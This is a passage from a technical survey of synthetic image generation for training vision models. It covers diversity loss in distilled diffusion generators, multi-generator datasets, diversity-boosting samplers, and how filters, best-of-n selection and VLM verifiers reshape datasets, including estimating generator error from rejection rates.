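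Anyone who has real images can also give them to the generator along with the text prompt. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) did this with real training images distorted by standard data augmentation. The real images kept the output close to the target domain, the distortion added variety, and classifiers trained on the generated images improved.

### Why distilled generators repeat themselves

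A seed is the number that determines the starting noise. With most generators, a new seed gives a visibly different image, but with distilled generators it often gives nearly the same one. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) compared partly finished images with the final ones. Distilled models had settled most of the composition after one step, while their slower base models needed about 30% of their steps to do so. For one distilled version of SDXL, images of the same prompt differed from each other by 22% less on average than the base model's did, as measured by DreamSim, a network trained to judge how different two images look to people.

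Distilled generators produce less varied layouts from the same prompt, probably because of how they use the network's first prediction. Pure noise contains no picture, so this prediction depends mostly on the prompt. A slow generator moves only a little towards it at first, which gives chance patterns in the noise many steps to grow into different layouts. A distilled generator moves most of the way in its first step, so it produces nearly the same layout each time, and its later steps refine the details.

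Bartkowiak and colleagues changed the first steps of FLUX.2-klein and trained classifiers on the resulting images. They used the same setup as in their guidance tests, with templates as prompts.

| How FLUX.2-klein starts | Accuracy on real images (%) |
|---|---|
| As released | 17.1 |
| First step left out | 31.8 |
| First steps taken by the slow base model | 39.9 |
| First step adapted to match the base model without guidance | 43.8 |
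| First step adapted to match the base model at default guidance | 20.1 |
| Slow base model throughout, without guidance | 44.7 |

The adapted versions use a low-rank update, a small addition to the network's weights. The update is trained to make the first step jump straight to the half-finished image that the base model would reach from the same noise. The sampler then switches the update off, and the released generator finishes the image. Training the update to match a guided base model recovered almost nothing, so much of the damage in the released generator may come from guidance that it learned to imitate during distillation. Leaving out the first step does not always help, since it lowered SD-Turbo's accuracy from 18.3% to 14.4%, while the low-rank update raised it to 43.7%.

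Richer prompts can partly replace variety between seeds. Adapting FLUX.2-klein raised accuracy by 26.9 points with template prompts and 6.4 points with captions of real images. The gain was 2.1 points with prompts written by a language model, largely because the released generator already did much better with such prompts. Detailed prompts made up for much less with SD-Turbo, where the gains for the same three kinds of prompts were 25.0, 20.7 and 16.7 points. SD-Turbo is built on an older base model, which may follow long prompts less closely.

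### Several images and several generators per caption

Brusini and colleagues use two measures to choose generators for PolyGen. Recognizability is the mean CLIPScore of a dataset's $N$ images $x_i$, each compared with its own caption $t_i$:

$$R=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(x_i,t_i).$$

For diversity, they sort the captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning, measure the spread $s_k$ of the images in each cluster $k$, and average the results:

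$$D=\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{1000}}{1000},\qquad s_k^2=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in C_k}\lVert v_i-m_k\rVert^2.$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for image $x_i$, $C_k$ is the set of $n_k$ images in cluster $k$, and $m_k$ is their average vector. Coverage compares the images with real ones, but neither of these measures does. An image that misses its prompt can raise diversity as much as a correct but unusual one does. A high CLIPScore also does not mean an image is close to a photograph. On 5,000 captions from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, SDXL-Turbo scored 31.7, the real photographs scored 30.3, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 30.0.

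By these measures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives high diversity and low recognizability, while SDXL-Turbo and SANA give low diversity and high recognizability. PolyGen uses images from all three and from Stable Diffusion 2. Brusini and colleagues argue that a model trained on images of the same caption from different generators should learn what the images share rather than each generator's quirks.

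They tested this by training CLIP models from scratch, each on 500,000 images. With four images per caption, that is only 125,000 captions. The baseline follows SynthCLIP, an earlier fully synthetic pipeline, and uses one Stable Diffusion 1.5 image per caption. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Images per caption | Generators | Linear probing | Few-shot | Image retrieval | Text retrieval | Zero-shot | Aggregate gain |
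|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49.1 | 61.6 | 11.6 | 15.9 | 8.15 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 48.9 | 61.5 | 12.8 | 17.6 | 8.92 | +6.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 14.8 | 19.4 | 9.56 | +14.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 48.9 | 62.0 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 9.86 | +19.0% |

Linear probing trains a simple classifier on the vectors from the frozen image encoder. The few-shot test has five classes with five examples each. Retrieval means finding the image that matches a caption, or the reverse, and succeeds if the correct match is among the top five results. Zero-shot accuracy is measured on ImageNet, also with five guesses allowed.

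The aggregate gain is the average relative change from the baseline over the $T=5$ tasks,

$$\Delta=\frac{100}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{M_i-B_i}{B_i},$$

where $M_i$ is the model's score on task $i$ and $B_i$ the baseline's. A task with a low baseline counts heavily. Image retrieval rose by 4.5 points, a relative gain of 39%, and the two retrieval tasks together supply more than three quarters of the 19.0%. Linear probing fell slightly.

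Most of the improvement is possible with one generator. Four images per caption from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone gave 14.1%, and using four generators instead added 3.8% over that result. The two figures have different baselines, so they do not sum to 19.0%. With several images per caption, the loss treats all of them as correct matches, as in StableRep, so the 14.1% reflects both the data and the change in training method. The result may also depend on the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 varies a lot between seeds, so a second image from the same caption adds something new. Extra images from a distilled generator would probably help less.

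The 3.8% is harder to interpret because the single generator in the table is always Stable Diffusion 1.5, so adding the others also brings in generators that follow prompts better. In a separate comparison with one image per caption, mixtures did better than individual generators, which suggests that the mixing itself helps. But the table has no error ranges. When Brusini and colleagues added a loss that pulls together the images of one caption, four generators gained only 0.4% over one.

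That extra loss gave the highest zero-shot accuracy, 11.3%, but cut linear-probing accuracy to 42.9%. Brusini and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that simple classifiers benefit from texture and other generator-specific cues, which the colleagues' training method removes.

All the scores are low in absolute terms. The best models find the right ImageNet class within five guesses about 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. The original CLIP learned from 800 times as many image-text pairs. Brusini and colleagues describe diversity as a better "scaling law" than more images from one source, but they tested only one dataset size.

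PolyGen also trains on hard negatives, captions in which a language model has changed one detail, such as "bird's eye view" to "sidewalk view". The generators make images for these captions too, and the share of hard negatives in each batch rises from zero to half during training. This is meant to teach the model how words relate, not just which objects are present. With three generators, scores rose from 55.4% to 58.1% on SugarCrepe, a test of such distinctions where guessing gives 50%, and from 36.7% to 41.6% on its harder successor, SugarCrepe++. The 9.1% gain reported for SugarCrepe++ in the abstract is actually the average of the relative gains on the two tests.

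### Samplers that push images apart

Several methods from 2026 make a pretrained generator produce more varied images without retraining it. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) introduces feature self-guidance, which generates a batch of images together and compares the network's internal features for them. During the first fifth of the denoising process, it pushes these features apart at an early layer. This can produce values that would never normally occur in the network, so the method passes the features through the same layer again and blends the result with the pushed-apart version. Adjusting the blend trades variety against prompt adherence.

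Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling*, change only the starting noise. Their method, MoNO, makes the images for a prompt one after another. For each new image it does the following:

1. It draws fresh noise and predicts the finished image in a single step.
2. It turns this prediction into a feature vector $v$ and computes the loss $\lVert Q^\top v\rVert^2$, where the columns of $Q$ span the features of the earlier images. The loss is large if the new image mostly repeats what those images already contain.
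3. It adjusts the noise to reduce the loss, usually four times, and then generates the image normally.

The adjustment changes only the large-scale variations in the noise and keeps their overall magnitude constant. Without the restriction to large-scale variations, CLIPScore fell from 0.332 to 0.301 and the images had visible artifacts.

*TokenRepel* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works on image patches. If a patch closely resembles one in another image of the batch, the method turns its internal vector away from the other patch's vector, so the vector for a dog's paw turns away from the vector for a similar paw but not from one for a patch of sky. It then removes the part of the change that points away from the prompt.

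| Method | Generator | Diversity | CLIPScore | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature self-guidance | FLUX.1-dev | 0.57 → 0.68 (DINO) | 32.43 → 32.05 | 1.59 → 1.70 s |
| MoNO, four adjustments | FLUX.2-klein 4B | 0.178 → 0.453 (DreamSim) | 0.338 → 0.332 | – |
| TokenRepel | FLUX.1-dev | 0.256 → 0.331 (DreamSim) | 0.361 → 0.362 | +15% |
| TokenRepel | FLUX.2-klein 9B | 0.196 → 0.264 (DreamSim) | 0.388 → 0.386 | +32% |

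DINO here means the average distance between images in DINOv2 features. The studies used different versions of these measures, and one multiplied CLIPScore by 100, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

The losses in CLIPScore look small, but CLIPScore can miss errors of detail that GenEval detects. TokenRepel lowered FLUX.2-klein's GenEval score from 88.1% to 85.3%, or about three more wrong images per hundred, each of which would have a wrong label in a training set. On FLUX.1-dev, the score fell by only 0.3 points.

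These methods have less to adjust in one-step generators. *STRIDE* (Yadav, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adds noise inside the network, along the directions in which its features already vary most. With FLUX.1-schnell, this reduced the average similarity between images of the same prompt from 0.738 to 0.683. The images also moved slightly closer to real photographs, with a standard distance measure falling from 6.27 to 5.74. Extra noise at the input reduced similarity further, to 0.661, but increased the distance from photographs to 9.03.

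None of these four studies trained a model on the images. Bartkowiak and colleagues did so for two of the methods, in the FLUX.2-klein test described above. Accuracy rose from 17.1% to 20.7% with feature self-guidance and to 26.8% with MoNO, but simply leaving out the first step gave 31.8%. MoNO's small groups may be part of the problem. The published method compares each image with at most three earlier ones, so 500 images of a class form 125 groups of four, and images in different groups can resemble one another. With groups of 32, accuracy reached 29.9%. Both methods also push images away from each other without reference to real photographs, so some of the added variety may be absent from the test images.

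## How generated images are accepted or rejected

Settings that make generated images more varied also produce more images that don't match their prompts, so most pipelines filter the images before training. A filter usually evaluates one image at a time, but its combined decisions change the mix of images that remains.

### What a filter does to the mix

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces image $x$, and $a(x)$ the chance that the filter accepts it. The kept images then follow

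$$q_{\text{kept}}(x)=\frac{q(x)\,a(x)}{\int q(x')\,a(x')\,dx'}.$$

The denominator is the share of generated images that the filter accepts. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If $a(x)$ were the same for every image, the filter would shrink the set without changing its mix of images.

Real filters accept some kinds of image more often than others. Suppose someone generates 10,000 images of trucks, most from the side and a few from above. The generator often gets the unusual angle wrong, so the filter accepts a smaller share of those images.

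| View | Generated | Share before | Acceptance | Kept | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 9,000 | 90% | 80% | 7,200 | 94.7% |
| From above | 1,000 | 10% | 40% | 400 | 5.3% |

If this filter never makes a mistake, it improves fidelity by raising the share of correct images from 76% to 100%, but it reduces diversity by lowering the rare view's share from 10% to 5.3%. The filter multiplies the ratio of rare to common images by $0.4/0.8$, halving it. A second filter with the same acceptance rates would halve the ratio again, leaving the rare view with a 2.7% share.

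A filter biased toward side views could produce the same numbers. In that case, some of the 600 rejected views from above were correct, and the filter discarded the images that were hardest to get.

Quotas can restore the balance, but only for the properties they cover. Generating 2,500 images viewed from above instead of 1,000 would leave about 1,000 after filtering. Zhou and colleagues keep exactly 1,000 accepted examples for each of their ten tasks, so their filter cannot change the balance between tasks, though it can still favour easy objects and angles within a task. *Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) ranks image-caption pairs within groups, keeps the top half of each group and limits how many pairs one image can supply.

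### Checking prompts before any image exists

Filters that work on text take the least compute. *Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a long series of filters used to build a dataset of about 6 million image-text pairs for fine-tuning text-to-image generators. A language model wrote 44.8 million prompts, many of them nearly identical even when they came from different processors with different random seeds. Making the model's word choice more random reduced the repetition somewhat but also produced malformed prompts.

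To remove duplicate prompts, Ma and colleagues used a sentence encoder to turn each prompt into a vector of 384 numbers, and treated two prompts as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. Comparing every pair would have taken about $10^{15}$ comparisons, so they compared prompts within 128 groups and then made another pass across groups. This left 5.56 million prompts. They decided against a faster method that compares overlapping strings of words, because prompts built on the same template can mean different things.

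A similarity threshold may also delete examples that a VLM needs to learn spatial relations. "A dumpster in front of a candle" and "a candle in front of a dumpster" probably lie close together in such a vector space, so the filter may delete one of them.

Next, a safety model screened the prompts for content such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation. This screen and a 150-word limit together removed about 1% of the remaining prompts. Another model checked whether each prompt matched its intended style and category, which removed about 6% more. These steps check only the prompts, so they cannot catch errors in the generated images.

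### Aesthetic scores

An aesthetic predictor is a small model trained on people's ratings of pictures. It gives each image a single score without using the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong object can pass. According to *BlendFusion* (2026), a pipeline that renders images for training diffusion models, low scores often correspond to poor lighting, surfaces with little detail or visible artifacts. Removing images with artifacts is useful, but removing badly lit ones may not be, because a VLM will have to handle many badly lit photographs.

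Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select the training images for the first versions of Stable Diffusion. In a collection of mostly modern art, 39% of 10,733 realist works scored at least 6, a common threshold. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached that score, and neither did any of the 6,191 images from the Metropolitan Museum's department for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Among web images, those with captions mentioning women were more likely to score above 6.5, and those with captions mentioning men were less likely to.

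These were web and museum images, but generated images in the same styles would presumably score about the same. A threshold of 6 would make $a(x)$ almost zero for abstract paintings, so generating more of them would hardly help.

Ma and colleagues use a different predictor with a threshold of 5.5, but they don't treat its scores as the truth. They show two sets of images in which the more natural-looking set scores lower, and they note that taste has moved from stylised pictures towards photographic ones.

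### CLIPScore thresholds

A low CLIPScore usually means that the image does not match its text or is hard to describe. Because CLIP summarises the whole picture in one vector, the score can stay high even when the number of objects is wrong or a boat points the wrong way.

A loose threshold removes very few pairs. *SD-MAR* (2026), a dataset for reasoning over several images, set its threshold at 15, although average scores ran from about 21 to 25. The filter removed 6 of 2,074 pairs in one category and none of the 3,927 in the other two.

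Keeping only the generated images with the highest CLIPScores can produce a worse training set than choosing images at random. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, selected images from a pool generated for ImageNet and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on them. With a million images, accuracy was 71.9% for a random selection and 62.6% for the images with the highest CLIPScores. With three million, the figures were 73.7% and 67.6%.

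Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to selecting typical images. They call a real image homogeneous if it is the nearest neighbour of at least one other image in its class, and heterogeneous otherwise. With three different image encoders, generated images with high CLIPScores lay closer to the homogeneous group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because homogeneous images are by definition ones that others resemble, and generated images in general also lay closer to that group. The loss of accuracy relative to random selection is better evidence.

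Some filters favour typical images by design. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) scores images by the usual text similarity plus closeness to the average vector of a group's real images. This keeps the set near the target group but penalises the group's unusual members.

Strict filtering also narrows sets of real images. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) reports that training CLIP on the best-scoring 10% of a web dataset gave higher ImageNet accuracy than training on the best 20%, but lower average accuracy across a wider range of tasks.

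A model trained to judge data quality could also replace CLIPScore. In *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small multimodal model on real images paired with captions of four quality levels. The worst captions were unrelated to the image, and the second-best got one property wrong. The classifier processed 130 samples a second, compared with 128 for CLIPScore on the same hardware. They used it to filter web data, so it remains unclear how well it would filter generated images. They tried to include generated images in its training data, but found that the generators kept producing images in particular styles, such as cartoons.

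### Keeping the best of several images

Best-of-$n$ selection generates $n$ images for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. According to *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025), the verifier that scores the images is typically a lightweight pretrained model that rates each candidate against the prompt. A larger $n$ makes a high score more likely but takes more compute. Ma and colleagues generate one to three candidates and keep the one with the highest aesthetic score.

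The effect on the mix can be worked out. Let $F(s)$ be the fraction of a prompt's images that score below $s$. An image with score $s$ wins if the other $n-1$ candidates all score lower, which has probability $F(s)^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ candidates may be the winner. So

$$q_{\text{kept}}(x)=q(x)\cdot n\,F(s(x))^{\,n-1}.$$

When only the highest-scoring of every $n$ generated images is kept, with $n=3$, an image of median score is 0.75 times as common among the kept images as among all generated images, and one that scores higher than 90% of the others is 2.4 times as common. With $n=10$, 65% of the kept images come from the top-scoring tenth of all generated images. If the score favours portraits, portraits will make up a larger share of the kept images.

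*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) measured this narrowing on ImageNet. As the search tried more starting noises, precision (the share of generated images that fall close to real ones) rose, while recall, an older metric related to coverage, fell. In a separate test with text prompts, searching hard for a high aesthetic score lowered CLIPScore, and searching hard for a high CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score.

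Best-of-$n$ keeps an image even when every candidate is wrong. *Flash-BoN* (2026) shows a case in which ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, gave by far its highest score to an image with a banana that violated the prompt. An evaluation that also used ImageReward would have recorded an improvement. Even with a perfect verifier, best-of-$n$ helps little when a generator's images barely change from seed to seed, as with many distilled generators.

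### A yes-or-no judgement by a vision-language model

A VLM can check one particular fact, such as which object is nearer. The check in VisionFoundry, the fourth step of the pipeline described earlier, works like this in detail:

1. **Rewrite.** The question "Does the snowbank look glossy?" and the answer "yes" become one sentence, "The snowbank looks glossy."
2. **Judge.** The verifier receives the image and the sentence. Its instructions are to decide whether they match overall, ignore minor details and answer with a single yes or no. Only an explicit yes counts as acceptance.
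3. **Edit.** After a no, the pipeline can send the image back to the generator with a request to make it match the sentence and change only what is necessary. The question and answer stay the same.
4. **Repeat.** The new image goes back to the judge, up to a maximum number of attempts.
5. **Drop.** If the image still fails, the pipeline discards it along with its question and answer, and draws a new combination of objects and scene.

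The verifier checks only the sentence. If the prompt asked for a snowy yard and the image shows dry pavement, the example still passes as long as the dumpster is nearer than the candle. The label is correct, but the image lacks the variety the prompt was meant to add. Dropping rejected images also makes difficult combinations rarer, because their replacements will probably be easier.

Editing rejected images counteracts this. If one round of edits repairs half of the rejected images in the truck example, acceptance rises to 90% for side views and 70% for views from above, and the share of views from above in the set rises from 5.3% to 8.0%. It isn't clear whether editing works better than generating another image. *Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) notes that few of the systems that check and correct their own images have been compared with plain resampling under the same verifier and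 budget.

Ma and colleagues filter finished images in two stages. They discard every image with an aesthetic score of 5.5 or below, then pass the rest to a VLM that reasons step by step before it answers. Its instructions contain a list of faults:

- a requested object is missing, or the number of objects is wrong;
- written text has a spelling error or distorted letters;
- colours, materials, sizes or positions differ from the prompt;
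- something appears that the prompt ruled out;
- a person or animal has extra fingers, missing limbs or merged body parts;
- objects float, melt into each other or break the perspective;
- the image has unintended blur, a watermark or an inconsistent style.

A single minor discrepancy is enough for rejection. Together the two stages removed about 70% of the image-text pairs.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
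|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the images | Training VLMs | Fine-tuning T2I generators |
| What the VLM checks | One sentence that contains the answer | The whole prompt and a list of visual faults |
| Minor errors | Ignored | Cause rejection |
| After a failure | Edit, try again, then drop | Drop |

Filters differ in strictness because the images serve different purposes. A VLM learning about depth can probably tolerate a six-fingered hand in the background, but a generator trained on the same image may learn to draw six-fingered hands.

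Ma and colleagues added the second stage because no ready-made automatic score met their standard. They found that HPSv2 and HPSv3, which predict which image people would prefer, often missed small mismatches and common artifacts. The reasoning VLM needs much more computation than these scores, and they describe it as highly accurate without giving error rates.

The counts published by Ma and colleagues show that rejection was uneven. They generated images from short original prompts and from longer rewritten versions of the same prompts. In the subsets with varied image shapes, prompts asking for long written text left 74,115 images when rewritten and 43,075 in their original form. For people doing activities, the rewritten prompts left fewer images than the originals, 149,561 compared with 174,234. The wording of a prompt can therefore change which subjects pass the filter. Ma and colleagues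 mention that this uneven rejection made the final mix differ slightly from their plan.

A strict judge can also split the prompt into small facts and check each one. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *FiRe* that one overall judgement is too coarse for prompts with many objects and relations. Their model draws an image, splits the prompt into facts such as "the oven is pink" and "there are three plates", answers yes or no to whether the image matches each fact, and turns the failures into a single editing instruction. Two rounds of correction raised its score on GenEval++, a demanding test of prompt-following, from 37.9% to 49.1%. The same model does the drawing, checking and editing, so it probably won't correct errors that it cannot recognise.

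*Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025) filters generated images with fixed questions about background, colour and texture. *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation* (2025) discards an image if any of its listed features is missing. That check took about a minute per image, while generating an image took 1.2 seconds.

Rules that reject an image if it fails any requirement favour simple pictures. If a generator gets each requirement right 95% of the time, independently of the others, an image with two requirements passes about 90% of the time and an image with ten passes about 60% of the time. The filtered set therefore contains fewer of the crowded scenes that are hard for VLMs.

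### Human review

A human reviewer can compare the image with the prompt, the question and the answer, and notice faults that no one specified in advance. Reviewing millions of images this way is impractical, so people mostly review images to test the automatic filter. *Flash-BoN* recommends manually checking a representative sample to see whether the verifier's judgements agree with actual quality, and warns that an old verifier may be too weak for a recent generator.

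The sample should include both accepted and rejected images, so that reviewers can find the filter's false accepts and the correct images it threw away. Zhou and colleagues reviewed every attempt in one production run for this reason.

People who judge images one by one will miss repetition, as an automatic verifier does. Laying out a few hundred images side by side would make the repetition obvious.

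### Filters that refer to real images

Someone who has real images can score a generated one against them. Liu and colleagues combine two quantities,

$$S=\alpha\,S_{\text{div}}+(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{fid}}.$$

$S_{\text{fid}}$ is the similarity between the generated image and a real one. $S_{\text{div}}$ is high when the generated image differs from that real image in a direction away from the class's typical examples. The method applies the score separately to the homogeneous and heterogeneous real images and keeps the best matches for each group, so that typical pictures cannot take up the whole budget. In the ImageNet test above, this selection gave 73.1% with a million images, against 71.9% for random selection.

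The best value of $\alpha$ depended on the generator. For StyleGAN2, the weakest of the three generators tested on CIFAR-10, it was close to 0, so fidelity was nearly all that mattered. The best value was higher for better generators, and it rose as more images were kept. A filter that checks only for correctness therefore helps less as generators improve.

Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, point out that some faults cannot be found in single images at all, and let the model in training decide. Their method, FROST, requires real images to be part of the training. For each generated image $i$ it computes

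$$u_i=\hat R^{\top} g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for that image, meaning the change in the model's weights that would affect its loss on the image most, and $\hat R$ is a running average of the gradients from real images. A positive $u_i$ means that learning from the generated image should also reduce the loss on real ones. To save computation, the method uses only the gradients of the model's final part.

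These scores are noisy, so FROST first compares each batch's average score with those of recent batches. If the average is normal, it keeps every image. Otherwise it drops roughly the lowest-scoring quarter. It also drops images with extremely high scores, because batches with very high scores helped early in training but not for long.

Wu and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, plus images from one of three generators. FROST dropped about a quarter of the generated images and raised accuracy by 0.58 to 1.14 points over keeping them all. Dropping the same number at random changed accuracy by −0.12 to +0.29 points. Two filters based on similarity to real images changed it by −0.39 to +0.45 points, no better overall than random dropping.

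### Improving the noise instead of rejecting the image

Rejection wastes finished images. The alternative is to change the starting noise until it leads to a good one. Ohkubo and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Noise Optimization for Synthetic VLM Training*, keep the generator's weights fixed and treat the noise $z$ as something to learn. In simplified form, for a prompt $t$ they look for

$$\max_{z}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\big(G(z,t),\,t\big),$$

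where $G(z,t)$ is the image that the generator makes from $z$, and $s_k$ is the similarity between image and text according to the $k$-th of $K$ embedding models, which are models like CLIP. The method repeatedly scores the image with all $K$ models and adjusts the noise to raise the result.

Ohkubo and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this to a filter. A single embedding model can be biased towards certain words or visual patterns, so a filter based on it keeps an unstable or overly narrow set. Requiring several models to agree would reduce this bias, but the chance that a finished image satisfies all of them falls quickly as models are added. If five models each accepted 70% of images independently, only 17% would pass all five. Real models partly agree with each other, so the loss would be smaller. Ohkubo and colleagues don't report how many images such a filter would reject.

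The approach also has the advantage of preserving the mix of prompts, because every prompt yields an image. A thousand prompts for trucks seen from above produce a thousand images, although some may still show the wrong angle. A filter would have removed most of those prompts from the set.

CLIP models trained entirely on optimised images were better at matching images and captions than models trained on ordinary images from the same generator. They ranked the correct match first 5.1 percentage points more often for SD-Turbo and 1.7 points more often for mini-SD, a small Stable Diffusion model. Using more denoising steps with ordinary noise may give part of this improvement. With a training set of 80% real and 20% generated images, optimised noise and 10 denoising steps gave a retrieval score of 23.7%, against 23.2% for ordinary noise and 20 steps. In zero-shot classification, ordinary noise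 with 50 steps scored 16.2%, against 16.0% for optimised noise.

Noise optimisation still depends on the models that score the images, and an image can score well on all of them and still be wrong. The image also becomes distorted if the noise moves too far from the random noise used to train the generator. Optimisation may also lead different seeds to the same high-scoring composition.

The outcome depends on the objective. *Noise Diffusion for Enhancing Semantic Faithfulness in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) adjusts the noise to raise a VLM's score for how well the image fits the prompt, so the VLM's assessment is used during generation. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) optimises noise for diversity, as MoNO does. Ohkubo and colleagues optimise only for agreement with the text, so diversity depends on the prompts and the generator.

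## What a rejection rate says about the generator

Rejection rates in studies from 2026 range from under 3% to over 90%. These rates depend on the verifier and the prompts as well as the generator. Verifiers discard some correct images and keep some wrong ones, and every generator fails more often on harder prompts, so two pipelines with the same generator can have very different rates.

### From rejection rate to error rate

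Let $e$ be the share of generated images that are wrong. The false accept rate $FA$ is the share of wrong images that the verifier keeps, and the false reject rate $FR$ is the share of correct images that it discards. The rejection rate $r$ adds up the wrong images it catches and the correct ones it discards:

$$r = e\,(1-FA) + (1-e)\,FR.$$

Anyone who knows the verifier's two error rates can solve this for the generator's:

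$$e=\frac{r-FR}{1-FA-FR}.$$

The invented figures below show how far $r$ and $e$ can drift apart. The last column is $e\cdot FA/(1-r)$.

| Verifier | $e$ | $FA$ | $FR$ | Rejection rate $r$ | Wrong images among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 3% | 9% | 26.6% | 0.8% |
| Strict | 20% | 1% | 40% | 51.8% | 0.4% |
| Lenient | 20% | 60% | 1% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Strict, with a better generator | 5% | 1% | 40% | 43.0% | 0.1% |

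The strict verifier rejects 43% of images from a generator that fails 5% of the time. The lenient one rejects under 9% of images from a generator that fails 20% of the time, and about one in eight of the images it keeps is wrong.

The formula becomes unusable as $FA+FR$ approaches 1, because the verifier then rejects correct and wrong images at almost the same rate and $r$ carries almost no information about $e$. The formula has no separate term for prompt difficulty because difficulty affects all three quantities. A harder prompt raises $e$ and often produces an image that is harder to judge, which raises $FA$ and $FR$ as well. The verifier's error rates measured on colour questions may therefore be wrong for depth questions.

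### VisionFoundry's audited run

Zhou and colleagues are among the few who published enough data to apply the formula. They ran VisionFoundry until it had kept 100 images, which took 140 attempts, then labelled all 140 by hand.

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99 | 10 | 109 |
| Wrong | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 140 |

So $r=40/140=28.6\%$, $FA=1/31=3.2\%$ and $FR=10/109=9.2\%$, which gives

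$$e=\frac{0.286-0.092}{1-0.032-0.092}=22.1\%.$$

The direct count, 31 wrong images out of 140, gives the same answer. The formula is needed only when the audit covers a small sample and a researcher knows just $r$ for the rest. For example, if the same verifier rejected 40% of a later batch, the generator's error rate there would be about 35%, provided that $FA$ and $FR$ stayed the same.

In this run the rejection rate overstated the generator's error rate by about six points, and a quarter of the discarded images were fine.

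The sample is small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 22% to 37% for $r$ and 16% to 30% for $e$. The estimate of $FA$ rests on a single image, and the data fit any value from under 1% to about 16%. This uncertainty barely affects the estimate of $e$, but it greatly affects the estimated number of wrong labels in the training set. One wrong image among 100 kept ones is compatible with a true share of 0.2% to 5.4%, or about 20 to 540 wrong labels in the full set of 10,000.

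We also can't tell from this run how the ten tasks differ. If the 140 attempts were spread evenly, each task would have 14, and four rejections out of 14 fit a true rate anywhere between 12% and 55%. The tasks probably do differ, because every example Zhou and colleagues print of a mistake by the generator or the verifier involves a question about which way something faces, as with the sailboat and the forklift described earlier. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 between verifier and manual labels (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and describe it as "indicative rather than universal".

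### Fine-T2I's 70%

The other counts that Ma and colleagues published for Fine-T2I are enough to reconstruct the 70% that their image filters removed.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Prompts written | 44,800,567 |
| Prompts left after removing near-duplicates | 5,555,147 |
| Prompts left after safety and length checks | 5,497,062 |
| Prompts left after style and category checks | 5,158,969 |
| Images entering the filters, at four per prompt | 20,635,876 |
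| Images kept | 6,145,693 |

Each prompt produced four images, because its original and rewritten versions were each used to generate one square image and one in a varied shape. The filters rejected 70.2% of the 20.6 million images, which matches the reported figure.

The abstract instead reports that "over 95%" of initial candidates were removed, a figure that probably counts from the original prompts. Four images for each of the original 44.8 million prompts would have made 179 million candidates, and 6.15 million is 3.4% of that. Most of these candidates were never generated, since removing near-duplicates alone cut 87.6% of the prompts. The 95% therefore mostly measures how often the language model wrote repetitive prompts, and is weak evidence about the image generators.

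The 70% excludes images discarded in the earlier best-of-$n$ selection. With one to three candidates for each of the 20.6 million places, the generator made between 20.6 and 61.9 million images, and between 70% and 90% of them never reached the dataset.

Choosing the best of several candidate images also lowers the rejection rate measured at the next step. If 40% of single images would pass the aesthetic threshold, the best of three independent images passes with probability $1-0.6^3\approx78\%$. The rejection rate therefore drops from 60% to 22%, although the generator is no better.

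Ma and colleagues give no error rates for their filters, so we can't solve for $e$. If we assume $FA=5\%$, the 70.2% rejection rate implies that 71% of images are wrong when $FR$ is 10%, and 45% when $FR$ is 50%. The pipeline counts an image as wrong even if it has only one minor discrepancy. The 70.2% also covers two generators, Z-Image, which made most of the images, and FLUX.2, which made the rest.

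The requested image shape also affects the rejection rate. With the original prompts, the filters rejected about 67% of the images in varied shapes and 75% of the square ones.

### A lenient reviewer and a strict program

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection*, report one of the lowest rejection rates. They wanted more images of damaged ceramic insulators to train a classifier that tells a broken shell from damaged glaze. For each image, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image a prompt and two real photographs of the same kind of damage. A reviewer who knew the defects then spent about ten seconds on each result, looking only for obvious failures.

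Out of 856 requests, the reviewer rejected 24 images and accepted 832, in eight batches of 104. Wang and Wang report a rejection rate of 2.9%, which is the number of rejections divided by the 832 accepted images. Dividing by all 856 requests gives 2.8%. Their rates for single batches range from 0 to 7.7%.

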